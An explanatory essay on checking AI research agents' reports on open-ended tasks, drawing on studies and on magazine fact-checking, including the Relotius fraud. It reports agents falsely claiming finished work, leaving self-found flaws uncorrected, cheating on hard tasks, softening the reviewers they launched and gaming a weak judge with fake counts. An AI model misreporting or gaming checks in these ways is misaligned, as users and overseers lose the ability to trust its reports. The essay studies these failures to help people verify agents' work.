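# Checking AI agents' work on open-ended tasks that no test can verify

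## What does it mean to verify a task that has no test?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, picking a tool at each one, such as a search engine, web browser, code interpreter or file system. A person usually describes the goal in ordinary language, then leaves the agent alone until it delivers a result. Verifying the result means establishing that the agent did what the person asked, which is much harder for some kinds of task than others.

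Some tasks come with a check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent books, changes and cancels flights. Each task has a target state for the airline's database, and the agent succeeds only if the database matches it at the end. A program makes the comparison, so nobody has to read the conversation. Programming tasks have similar checks, with tests that run the new code and compare its output with the expected output. The strictest checks are in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat this as the purest case of work that a machine can check.

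Even where tests exist, they miss part of quality. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test scores with manual review of an agent's work on 18 programming tasks. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions METR's staff read was ready for a project to adopt without further work. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written submissions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had adopted). The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Tests also contain errors. OpenAI's audit, *Separating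 signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming problems, are broken, with some tests rejecting correct code and others accepting incomplete fixes.

### Open-ended tasks and the agents that do them

Open-ended tasks, such as writing research summaries, market analyses, plans and essays, have many acceptable results. No test or comparison with a target state can settle whether the agent completed one. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two experts given the same question will write different reports that may be equally good, so a mismatch with any one reference answer is weak evidence that a report is bad. Reference answers are also expensive. According to *VADE* (2026), those for open-ended professional analysis need expert review, and experts still write most such tasks themselves.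 *VADE* offers a way to verify these answers without experts, but for tasks that its own software generates for testing and training. Someone with a new question has no reference answer.

The other difficulty is the effort that checking takes. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, while an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Some tasks are easy to check partly because someone did the hard part of the checking beforehand, by writing an answer key for a competition problem or good test cases for code. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on. A research report lacks at least two of them, general agreement on what a good solution is and a check that takes seconds.

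Deep research agents do this kind of work. They search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report and could draw on hundreds of sources. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that products from several companies are converging on the same loop, in which the agent plans sub-questions, retrieves pages, reads them, updates its understanding of the subject, and repeats these steps until it can write the report.

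*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's loop to two tools. A search returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each hit, and a fetch returns the full page. The report r is a function of the question q and the pool of evidence D that the agent gathers, written r = f(q, D). The function f is the language model, which also retains what it learned in training. A sentence in the report may therefore come from a page the agent opened, a snippet of a page it never opened, or the model's memory, and it looks the same in all three cases.

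### Four questions about one report

Suppose a school board asks a deep research agent whether banning phones in schools improves results. The agent returns a 12-page report with 120 factual claims and 60 citations, each to a different source. The report's only calculation is an average of the test-score effects from five studies. In a note at the front, the agent writes, "I read all 60 sources in full", and on the last page it recommends that the board ban phones for the whole school day.

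Is the task complete? The board cannot answer that directly, because it bundles together four questions that call for different evidence.

| Question | Parts of the phone-ban report | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the content claims true? | The 120 factual claims, with their 60 citations; the arithmetic of the average | The cited sources, other sources on the same facts, a second run of the sum |
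| Are the process claims true? | "I read all 60 sources in full" | A record that the software keeps of the run |
| Is everything relevant covered? | Whatever the 12 pages leave out | A list or a search from outside the report |
| Is the judgement sound? | The recommendation; the choice to average those five studies | A close look at the reasoning by someone who knows the subject |

A content claim is a statement in the delivered text about the world, such as a figure, a date or a finding. Checking a claim against its citation shows whether the source supports it, but not whether it is true. Ben Avraham and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct claim with a supporting citation and a plausible false claim with a citation that matched it equally well. As the team swapped in more of the false claims, an existing benchmark's citation score did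 not change, because the benchmark compares claims only with their cited sources. Papers also use "factuality" to mean different things. In *Thomson* (2026) it means that a report's citations support its claims, in *DREAM* it means that the claims are true whatever their citations, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses the word for both measures.

Agents can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source agents. The agent with the highest score for factual accuracy (58) scored less than 5 for citations, mainly because it rarely attached a source to a claim. The agent with the highest citation score, only 16, had the lowest accuracy score (45).

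A process claim is a statement by the agent about what it did. "I read all 60 sources in full" could be false even if all 120 content claims are true, since the agent might have opened 25 pages and relied on search snippets for the rest. Yu and colleagues, who compiled their list of errors from step-by-step records of agents at work, call this surface-level skimming. Checking the claim requires such a record, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. If the record contains fewer than 60 fetched pages, the claim is false. If it contains all 60, the text of every page reached the model, but the model may not have used all of it, which Yu and colleagues list as a separate error.

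Such records are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Benchmarks for research reports don't assess the agent's process either. Ben Avraham and colleagues sorted the criteria of five existing benchmarks into four categories: presentation, compliance with the task, depth of analysis and quality of sources. None of these covers how the agent did the work, and the method in their own paper, *DREAM*, does not assess it either.

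An omission is something relevant that the report should contain but doesn't. *DeepFact* (2026) lists omitted counter-evidence as a separate type of error, with the example of a report that cites a trial but ignores a larger meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) contradicting it. The phone-ban report could have this fault even if all 120 of its claims were correct. Checking those claims would not reveal it, so the checker also needs some idea of what the report should contain.

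*Thomson* applies that idea by giving each question a list of items, some required and others merely helpful, and a grader decides how far the report addresses each one. If N is the number of required items, R the credit earned on them, and H the credit earned on helpful items, the completeness score is (R + H) / (N + H). A report that covers 8 of 10 required items scores 0.80, and covering two helpful items as well raises the score to 10/12, or about 0.83. Only leaving out required items counts against a report. The list's author therefore decides what can count as an omission, and the list won't include a study its author has never heard of.

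Judgement is needed to decide how much weight a weak study deserves, whether five studies are similar enough to average, and what the board should do, because the facts alone don't settle these questions. Suppose all five studies took place in secondary schools, but the board runs primary schools. The recommendation may be wrong even though every figure and the average are correct. To find out, someone has to lay out the argument and check each step. People who agree on all the facts can also disagree about the recommendation, because one cares more about exam results and another about whether parents can reach their children.

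### What a program can check and what a person can

An open-ended report has no test as a whole, but many of its parts do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by what a verifier would need. In the first, the question alone determines the answer. In the second, the answer also depends on further context, and a verifier that has this context can check whether a given answer matches the correct one. Tasks in the third group have no efficient verifier.

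That classification applies to whole tasks, but one report can contain parts of every kind. If a report gives five numbers and their average, the average can be checked from those numbers alone. Checking a quotation also requires the source page, but a program can then compare the two passages character by character. No comparable check can determine whether the report treats the studies for and against a ban evenly. A careful reader can still learn a good deal about that, for instance by noticing that the report describes the weaknesses of the studies against a ban but omits those of the studies for it. Another careful reader may accept that observation but give it less weight, so the user will still have to do some of the weighing.

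A program can check some parts of the four questions, while other parts need a person. It can mostly check the process claim by counting the fetched pages in a record. But many content claims, such as "teachers generally welcome bans", are too vague for a program to check until a person has decided what they mean. For coverage, finding one overlooked study proves an omission, but a search that finds none can't rule one out, because a longer search might find it.

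### Why good prose is not evidence

A reader short of time may judge a report by how well it is written. But a model can write equally well with plenty of evidence or almost none, so the quality of the writing reveals little about the evidence. For each of 10 complex questions, Ben Avraham and colleagues produced a sound report and an equally fluent one with circular arguments or unsupported claims planted in it. An existing AI grader, a language model that scores other models' work, marked the flawed versions down by only about 9% on average and scored several of them above their sound counterparts. The team's own grader, which can search for outside evidence, marked them down by about 40%. The sample is small, and the team had an interest in its own grader doing well, but the existing grader scored some flawed reports higher than sound ones, so it was clearly responding to something other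 than the reasoning.

Human readers have a similar weakness. People generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), a study led by Mark Steyvers at UC Irvine, found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence even where the extra length added no accuracy. *Diptych* (2026) gives an example from an AI tool for comparing pieces of music. After working with the tool, users often gave longer judgements than before and used more technical terms, such as tempo in beats per minute and stereo width, without a matching rise in support from experts.

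Tone is also a poor guide to how well a claim is supported. When OpenAI launched its research agent, it acknowledged that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately, so a claim backed by one doubtful source could sound as confident to the school board as a claim backed by ten good ones.

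## How far can the agent's own account be believed?

The note at the front of the phone-ban report, "I read all 60 sources in full", is a claim about how the agent worked, and agents sometimes get such claims badly wrong. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files and asked it to flag the problems in each and fix what it could. The agent attached a full report and said it had dealt with all 80, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, since Nolan heard it from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. However, OpenAI acknowledged a similar fault in 2025, saying that its programming agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that did not exist.

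Neither case shows how often this happens. To find that out, someone has to collect many complete runs, keep the files, and compare what the agents wrote about their work with what they did.

### Eight hundred research runs, checked against their files

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They began with 5,878 scientific papers and built AutoResearchEval, a collection of 100 tasks in seven fields, released in August 2026. For each task, the agent receives a summary of what scientists knew before a given paper and the question they had left open, but not the paper's findings. It then plans a study, searches the literature, runs code, analyses the results, writes a report and reviews its own report. Seventy of the tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a score that the agent can try to improve.

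The team tested eight set-ups, each combining a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it running. Six used Claude Code, two with Anthropic models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) and four with models from Chinese companies. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. Every set-up tried every task once, which gave 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

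Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they found into 45 types. An AI judge then compared the report from each of the 800 runs with the code, logs and data behind it. The judge works like an AI grader but labels failures instead of awarding marks. Four of the types directly affect whether a user can believe the agent's account.

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
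| The agent describes a method that its code never implements | 72.1% | A report describes a second-order calculation of gravitational effects, but the code uses a hand-written polynomial |
| The agent makes a claim that cannot be traced to any run | 60.5% | A report gives a slimmed-down neural network's energy use as 596 picojoules, but the data file has 1,191, the same as before slimming |
| The agent overstates success and buries negative results | 78.1% | A report leads with a 9.8-fold improvement in an image detector whose score rose from 0.015 to 0.15, when a usable one needs well over 0.5 |
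| The agent finds a serious flaw in its self-review and leaves it uncorrected | 82.5% | A chemistry report keeps its headline contrast of 2.0 against 0.0, although the agent's review notes that the method forces the 0.0 |

The last of these was the most common of all 45. In one example, an agent working on forecasting the load of heating and cooling systems tested whether a simple, interpretable model could beat a neural network. The abstract opens with the claim that it did, by 22.4%. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". The network had explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that over 60% is typical. Retraining the network, or adding a simple baseline that takes one line of code, would have dealt with the problem. The agent did neither, so someone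 who reads only the abstract will come away with a claim that the agent disowns later in the report.

Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems forces the agent to change its report in response to its self-review. The same model writes both in the same run. They suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. Until software does this, a user can read the self-review before the abstract and check whether the main conclusion still holds given the review's criticisms.

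These percentages are less exact than they look. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 separate issues in a run, and a checking program normally rejected any audit with fewer than 28. The next attempt then had to contain at least five more issues than the rejected one. These quotas may have led the judge to count small faults as failures. A standing rule also told it to flag any flaw that an agent named but did not correct, which is the 82.5% category. The team has less confidence in the group that includes this category, because the categories in it require judging the agent's reasoning. On runs that human experts had also labelled, about one in seven of the failures that the judge marked did not match the experts' labels. It is safe to conclude that these faults were common in these runs, but the true figure for any of them could differ from the one in the table by more than a few points.

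The set-ups differed most in how often the agent invented results. The judge found this in 3 of 100 runs with each of the two Anthropic models and in 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims, such as a method that the code never carried out, appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight set-ups. On this evidence, a user who switches to a stronger model can expect fewer invented results, but not a written account that matches the work much better.

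### What a grader misses without the files

In one of the 800 runs, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, to see how far each explained its subject by environment or by heredity. The agent reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued all 30 explicit environmental annotations in Dugdale's text and all 14 hereditarian assertions in Estabrook's. It called this a "qualitative cross-validation" of its main scores. The run contains no such catalogue, and the numbers 30 and 14 appear nowhere in its code. The code holds only two lists, of 10 and 11 features, and the agent had given each feature a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also wrote that it had coded both texts in full, although the pages it fetched had been cut off partway.

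An AI grader gave the result full marks on every dimension. It never compared the report with the code, and the false passage describes specific work that a careful researcher would do. A school board that reads "I read all 60 sources in full" is likewise relying on the agent's account without checking it against what the agent did.

Fei and colleagues measured how much difference the files make. Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, and the team compared the experts' labels with the judgments of two AI judges, both using Claude Opus 5. One judge read the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and tool calls, in a single pass. The other could open every file from the run and execute code.

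The team reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because most of the 45 failures are absent from any one run, so a judge that marked nothing would still agree with the experts on most labels. The transcript-only judge reached a kappa of 0.53, the judge with the files 0.75, and the experts among themselves 0.85. The judge with the files found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and the transcript-only judge found 64%.

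Access to files doesn't explain the whole gap, because the better judge also followed detailed instructions over many steps. The team had refined its categories on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs might be lower. Even so, a judge given a transcript, which is more than most users look at, still missed over a third of the failures.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes much the same behaviour from his own work. He writes that agents stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems, and often cheat on very hard tasks without making this clear. His experience comes mostly from two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

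Several of his examples come from programming work that tests did not cover. He asked Opus 4.5 to change a codebase so that it could run jobs in parallel and interrupt them. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it did not build the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the agent described the old functions as kept for compatibility. In another case, a script for setting up new machines failed with error messages, but the agent reported that the job was done. In a small research project to reproduce a published experiment, the agent left out substantial parts without mentioning the gaps.

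The agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it is hard to see at a glance whether the work is complete. Greenblatt says he almost never saw one volunteer that it might have done a poor job. Some reports had a section on limitations, but it usually described a skipped step in terms that hid the omission.

He acknowledges that his use is unusual. He often gives agents work near the limit of what they can do and leaves them running for long periods under software that launches more agents. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see far fewer of these failures. In many of his cases, he can't tell whether the agent behaved badly or just lacked the ability. He gives no rates, except to say that he saw cheating well over half the time on certain kinds of task. The essay is best read as a skilled user's description of what these failures look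 like. AutoResearchEval adds rougher evidence of how common they are.

Greenblatt's explanation starts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader cannot tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, both earn the same score, and training favours the second because it takes less work. Admitting to a skipped step can lose marks, because it shows the grader where to look. The problem is smaller on tasks with a reliable test, since looking finished isn't enough to pass. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". Training against a written list of criteria can also encourage it, if a model can meet the criteria on the surface.

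Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon who spoke to Nolan, adds a second incentive. Human graders favoured long answers because they looked thorough, but long answers are expensive to produce, so developers began to reward shorter ones. If developers reward brevity too strongly, models quietly do less than the user asked. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but neither man presents an experiment that isolates the cause.

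### AI reviewers can believe the write-up

One remedy is to have a second AI review the work. Greenblatt does this routinely and finds that it helps. When he tells a fresh copy of the model to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work, it describes the work reasonably accurately in straightforward cases.

Review by a second agent is less reliable when the first agent can influence it. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review gentler. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Reviewers with no such instruction missed cheating much more often. Their verdicts could also be a poor measure of real progress, because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked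 better despite achieving less.

When a reviewer did find missing work, the agent often called it future work or claimed to have run out of time, though nobody had set a deadline. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. Greenblatt estimates that he resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another by tailoring review steps and instructions to it. He relied on his own judgement about what to look for, and he expects a general-purpose reviewer to do less well.

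The school board should therefore give a reviewer the question, the report and the sources, but not the agent's description of how thorough it was. The board should also write the reviewer's instructions itself.

### Have newer models improved?

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents. He put the chance that it would be almost completely gone at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work.

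Anthropic's own documents are more favourable. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, the company called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt was sceptical because the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led him to expect well-behaved models, and because a fixed set of tests may miss misbehaviour if it appears mainly at the limit of what each new model can do. He also noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

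When *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) was discussed on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, an employee of an AI company did not dispute Greenblatt's observations but thought he had given too little weight to the good news that current models don't pursue harmful goals of their own or plot against their overseers. Other users recognised the behaviour. One wrote that Opus 4.6 broke something several times a week, then called the failing test an old problem without checking whether it had failed before. Another, who had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models heavily, found OpenAI's better on the whole, though some releases were worse than the ones they replaced.

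The same discussion contains two reports of progress. Anthropic claimed in its announcement of Opus 4.7 that the model improved on many of the behaviours Greenblatt had described. A participant also quoted the Mythos Preview system card on the more serious problem of models covering up what they had done. Anthropic wrote there that such cover-ups were very rare in earlier versions and that it had seen no clear case in the final one. But a model that never covers anything up can still fail to mention a step it skipped, so the second report does not answer the complaint about overselling.

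The year in Greenblatt's forecast ends in April 2027. AutoResearchEval tested a later model than his, Opus 4.8, whose runs had the fewest types of failure of the eight set-ups, about 14 per run against 18 for the worst. But the study did not run Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on the same tasks, so we can't tell from it how much changed between versions.

### Asking the agent whether it did everything

The easiest check is to ask the agent. Greenblatt found that when an agent had left something out without saying so and he asked it "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically said at once that it had not. When he asked whether the agent in the example above had really converted the code, it told him that it hadn't. The company employee who objected to his tone agreed that current models will generally admit to mistakes when asked directly.

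How a question is worded affects what an agent discloses. Greenblatt had agents build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions in the first version gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately. The school board might ask, "Which of the 60 sources did you open, which did you see only as search snippets, and which did you not finish?" This wording makes it easy for the agent to admit that it did not read every source in full. Leading questions can mislead the agent, however, since models sometimes take "look for issues" as a hint that there must be one.

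An agent's assurance that its work is sound is much weaker evidence than its admission of a problem. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, used Claude to write a paper and kept asking it to look for mistakes until it found no more. In a blog post that one of the LessWrong participants quoted, he reports that a plot with a convincing uncertainty band was still largely fake. Claude had dropped one of the required sources of variation because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

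Sometimes the agent admits a problem only after the user has found it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5, while helping him with that paper, presented accurate tables from his result files along with three invented claims about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. The model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," only after he had noticed inconsistencies, challenged it and checked the documents. In this single case, checking a few of the figures would not have protected him, because the tables were accurate.

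How much we can learn by asking an agent whether it did everything depends on how often agents admit to omissions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents leave out something important in 30% of reports and wrongly confess to an omission in 5% of the complete ones. If they admit to omissions 80% of the time, an answer of "yes, I did everything" lowers the chance of an omission from 30% to about 8%. If they admit to them only 20% of the time, the same answer lowers it to about 27%, and the board has learned almost nothing. Neither Greenblatt nor the people who replied to him give a rate for open-ended work. The question is still worth asking, because it takes a few seconds and the user can learn from an admission where to look.

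An agent's stated confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. Sánchez gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% after he re-examined the scoring, which had marked some correct answers wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely between models. Among answers with a confidence of 90 or more, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98 and 81% of its answers were right, while Fable 5's average was about 94 and 89% were right.

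How far an agent's account can be believed also depends on what the agent gains by its answer. Greenblatt's software would not let an agent stop until it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. Agents sometimes declared this when it was plainly untrue. They needed the declaration to end the job, whereas an agent questioned afterwards has less to gain from a false yes.

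### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to build that difference into training with "confessions", which it introduced in a December 2025 paper. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning and adds further results. After the model answers a request, the system asks it to write a confession that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, says whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate AI judge scores the confession only for honesty. This doesn't change the score for the original answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever score it gained by cheating.

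The argument that this should produce honesty depends on probabilities. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming task's tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it will cheat to maximise its score. When the model is then asked to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but honesty is still the better choice if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect that it will, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and verifying one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

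They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true count was, and the judge became worse at catching violations as training went on. Over the same period, the accuracy of the model's confessions rose and eventually approached 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that it had labelled its sentences with the numbers 12 and 18 but had not met the counts.

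In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, on kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because the untrained model already tended to say so or not mention the subject. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was significantly more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective, while the untrained version was more often unsure whether it had happened. Results varied between tests, and confessions appeared to get worse on one that measured whether models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say why.

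The method has limits that matter for research reports. Models are more likely to fail to confess mistakes they made through confusion than those they made on purpose, and an agent that misread a study without noticing doesn't know there is a mistake to confess. A fixed format may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. The company that developed the method also ran the tests. A user can still use the format without the training by asking the agent to list every part of the request and say whether each was done, partly done or skipped.

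Training models to admit falsehoods had a more dramatic effect, though in a more artificial setting. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) questioned models that were pursuing a hidden objective. Without the training, the model lied about the objective, and questioning detected it with an F1 score of 0, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. After the training, the score was 0.98. The training consisted of short conversations in which a model answered a factual question, falsely half of the time, and then said truthfully whether it had lied. Because the untrained model lied when asked, unlike the agents in Greenblatt's account, readiness to admit a skipped step may not carry over to a model with something to hide. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) found in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the training also led models to make more factual mistakes on questions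 like those they were trained on, which would outweigh the benefit for a research agent.

### Lying, confabulation or carelessness

If an agent says it read 60 sources but opened only 25, it may have lied, confabulated or been careless. It lied if it had the information that it opened 25 and wrote 60 to mislead. It confabulated if it produced a plausible description of research with no basis in the run and no sign that it believed otherwise. It was careless if it had some basis for the claim, such as a list of 60 search results, but did not check how many it had opened.

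A record of the run can expose a false claim and show whether the agent had the contrary evidence. In the heating and cooling study, the agent knew about the problem, because it wrote that the finding was uninterpretable. It is still unclear why the claim stayed in the abstract. The agent may have meant to deceive, or it may have written the review as one more required section and never gone back to the abstract.

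Even the model's written reasoning may not show whether it meant to deceive. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model that was about to label its sentences with word counts wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. So it knew the labels might be wrong, which is more than carelessness, but it did not write that they were wrong or that it wanted to fool anyone.

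Greenblatt says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies. He suspects that their misleading accounts come from a mixture of habits from training, motivated reasoning and confabulation. When a model promptly admits an omission on being asked, it may have known all along, but it may also have discovered the omission only by rereading the conversation to answer. One agent that had blamed time pressure later told him that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt doubts that this explanation is much more reliable than another AI's reading of the same transcript, because the model probably has too little insight into its own workings.

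A careless agent may correct itself if the user asks it to look again, and one that confabulates may do so if it has to cite the page or file behind each claim. Neither request is enough if the agent is lying, and the user then needs a record that the agent could not have written or edited.

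## How do magazine fact-checkers and peer reviewers check work they did not do?

Long before AI agents existed, editors had to judge work they had not done. A magazine editor cannot repeat a reporter's trip to Iraq, and a journal editor cannot rerun a clinical trial. So magazines have long given stories to fact-checkers, and journals have sent papers to other researchers in the field. Some failures of both methods are well documented.

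### How a magazine checks a story

Borel's *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking, Second Edition* distinguishes two main models. Reporters do most of their own verification in the newspaper model, while an independent checker does it in the magazine model. The magazine model is closer to the position of someone who receives a finished report from an agent, but it is expensive and many publications do without it. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), a study of science publications for a journalism programme at MIT, found that only about a third of outlets employed independent checkers and about another 15% relied on copy editors, according to a summary by the World Federation of Science Journalists.

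Before the fact-checker sees a story, the writer has to supply a source for each fact. The Science Writer's *Fact-Based Reporting and Annotating Guide* applies this rule even to quotations and scenes the writer witnessed, and calls for enough detail that the checker can find each source easily. Nieman Storyboard (2025) advises writers to note their sources while writing the first draft. The writer then gives the checker the annotated story and its supporting material, such as documents, interview notes and recordings.

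According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101*, the checker next reads the whole story, then goes through it again and marks every fact, including those that seem obviously true. Because people can be slow to reply, the checker contacts them early and works on the easier facts while waiting, ticking off each fact once it is confirmed. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a passage from Borel's book in which John Banta, head of research at Vanity Fair, compares the job to taking the engine out of a car and pulling it apart.

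NC State University's guide tells fact-checkers to ask the people in a story to confirm or correct the facts, preferably by phone or video. Opinions attributed to those people don't need checking. The checker then lists what is wrong and, separately, what could be clearer, and the editors decide how to change the text.

Suppose the phone-ban report says, "A secondary school in Leeds banned phones in 2023, and its exam results rose by 6%." A checker would mark the type of school, the city, the year, the rise and its size. Even if a newspaper article supported all five, the checker would still call the school. The head teacher might explain that the 6% was for mathematics only and that results in other subjects had not changed, so the sentence was misleading even though it matched the article. The checker would learn this from the call because the head teacher knows the facts and did not write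 the story.

### The reporter who was the only witness

Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) describes how fact-checking failed at one of the magazines best equipped to do it. The German news magazine had about 80 people in its documentation department, about 50 of whom checked stories. Der Spiegel reporter Claas Relotius still published invented material for years and won about 40 journalism prizes. A three-person commission investigated after the fraud came out in December 2018. One member, Brigitte Fehrle, writes that almost all of his texts turned out to be incorrect or completely false (Fehrle, in *The Relotius Scandal*). The other two members worked for the magazine, and Relotius declined to speak to them, so the inquiry gives only his colleagues' side, though it is very critical of the magazine.

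Many of his stories took place in war zones, prisons and remote towns. When the checkers could not confirm a detail, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on the spot. He also steered them towards trivial points, asking them to look again at one passage and telling them not to bother with another because the local police had given him the information. The magazine's rules required less checking of descriptions of places and people's surroundings in this kind of story, so much of what he invented was in the parts that were checked least. Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism told reporters at the time that fact-checking departments can catch inaccuracies but aren't designed to catch deliberate fabrication (Bangor Daily News (2018)).

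That explains only part of the failure, because the checking also missed errors that anyone could have found. A story about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, gave the wrong distances and the wrong share of Trump voters, as The German Times points out. In 2015, a reader found errors in another story with a simple Google search and emailed a detailed list to the editor-in-chief and the head of Relotius's department, but never received an answer. The magazine had 50 checkers, but only one checker and a half-time colleague handled all of that department's stories, whatever the subject or country. Specialists checked the stories from other departments.

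The heads of the documentation department later concluded that a very careful checker could have exposed the fabrications if they had doubted the author from the start. The commission thought that the overlooked errors, taken together, might have changed how colleagues saw his work. Similarly, if several of the claims that a user can check in an agent's report are wrong, the user has less reason to believe the ones that only the agent could know.

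Other people's confidence in the checkers made matters worse. A team from the magazine's television company went to Iraq to film a boy from one of his stories and found that the boy had a different name, was in a different prison and was probably not the brother of the other boy in the story. The team didn't pursue these discrepancies, partly because they assumed that the documentation department had checked the article.

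### How the fraud came out

In November 2018, freelance reporter Juan Moreno was working with Relotius on a story about migrants and an armed militia on the US-Mexico border. Moreno noticed that the main militia member, whom Relotius called Chris Jaeger, appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof. He warned the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

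Moreno then sent his evidence to the head of the department, who passed it to Relotius and asked for a written reply. That gave Relotius time to prepare a defence. Meanwhile, the magazine printed a cover story that included passages he had written about Kiribati, a Pacific island nation he had never visited. Moreno went to Arizona at his own expense and filmed Maloof and another militia member, Tim Foley, who both said they didn't know Relotius.

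When his editors showed him the videos, Relotius pulled up an email on his phone in which Foley's wife seemed to confirm that the two men had spoken. He had altered the email, and in the original she asked how he could write about the group without having been there. One of the editors found the altered version so convincing that he began to doubt the videos. The magazine established that the email was forged only when it opened Relotius's work email account, and he confessed the same day.

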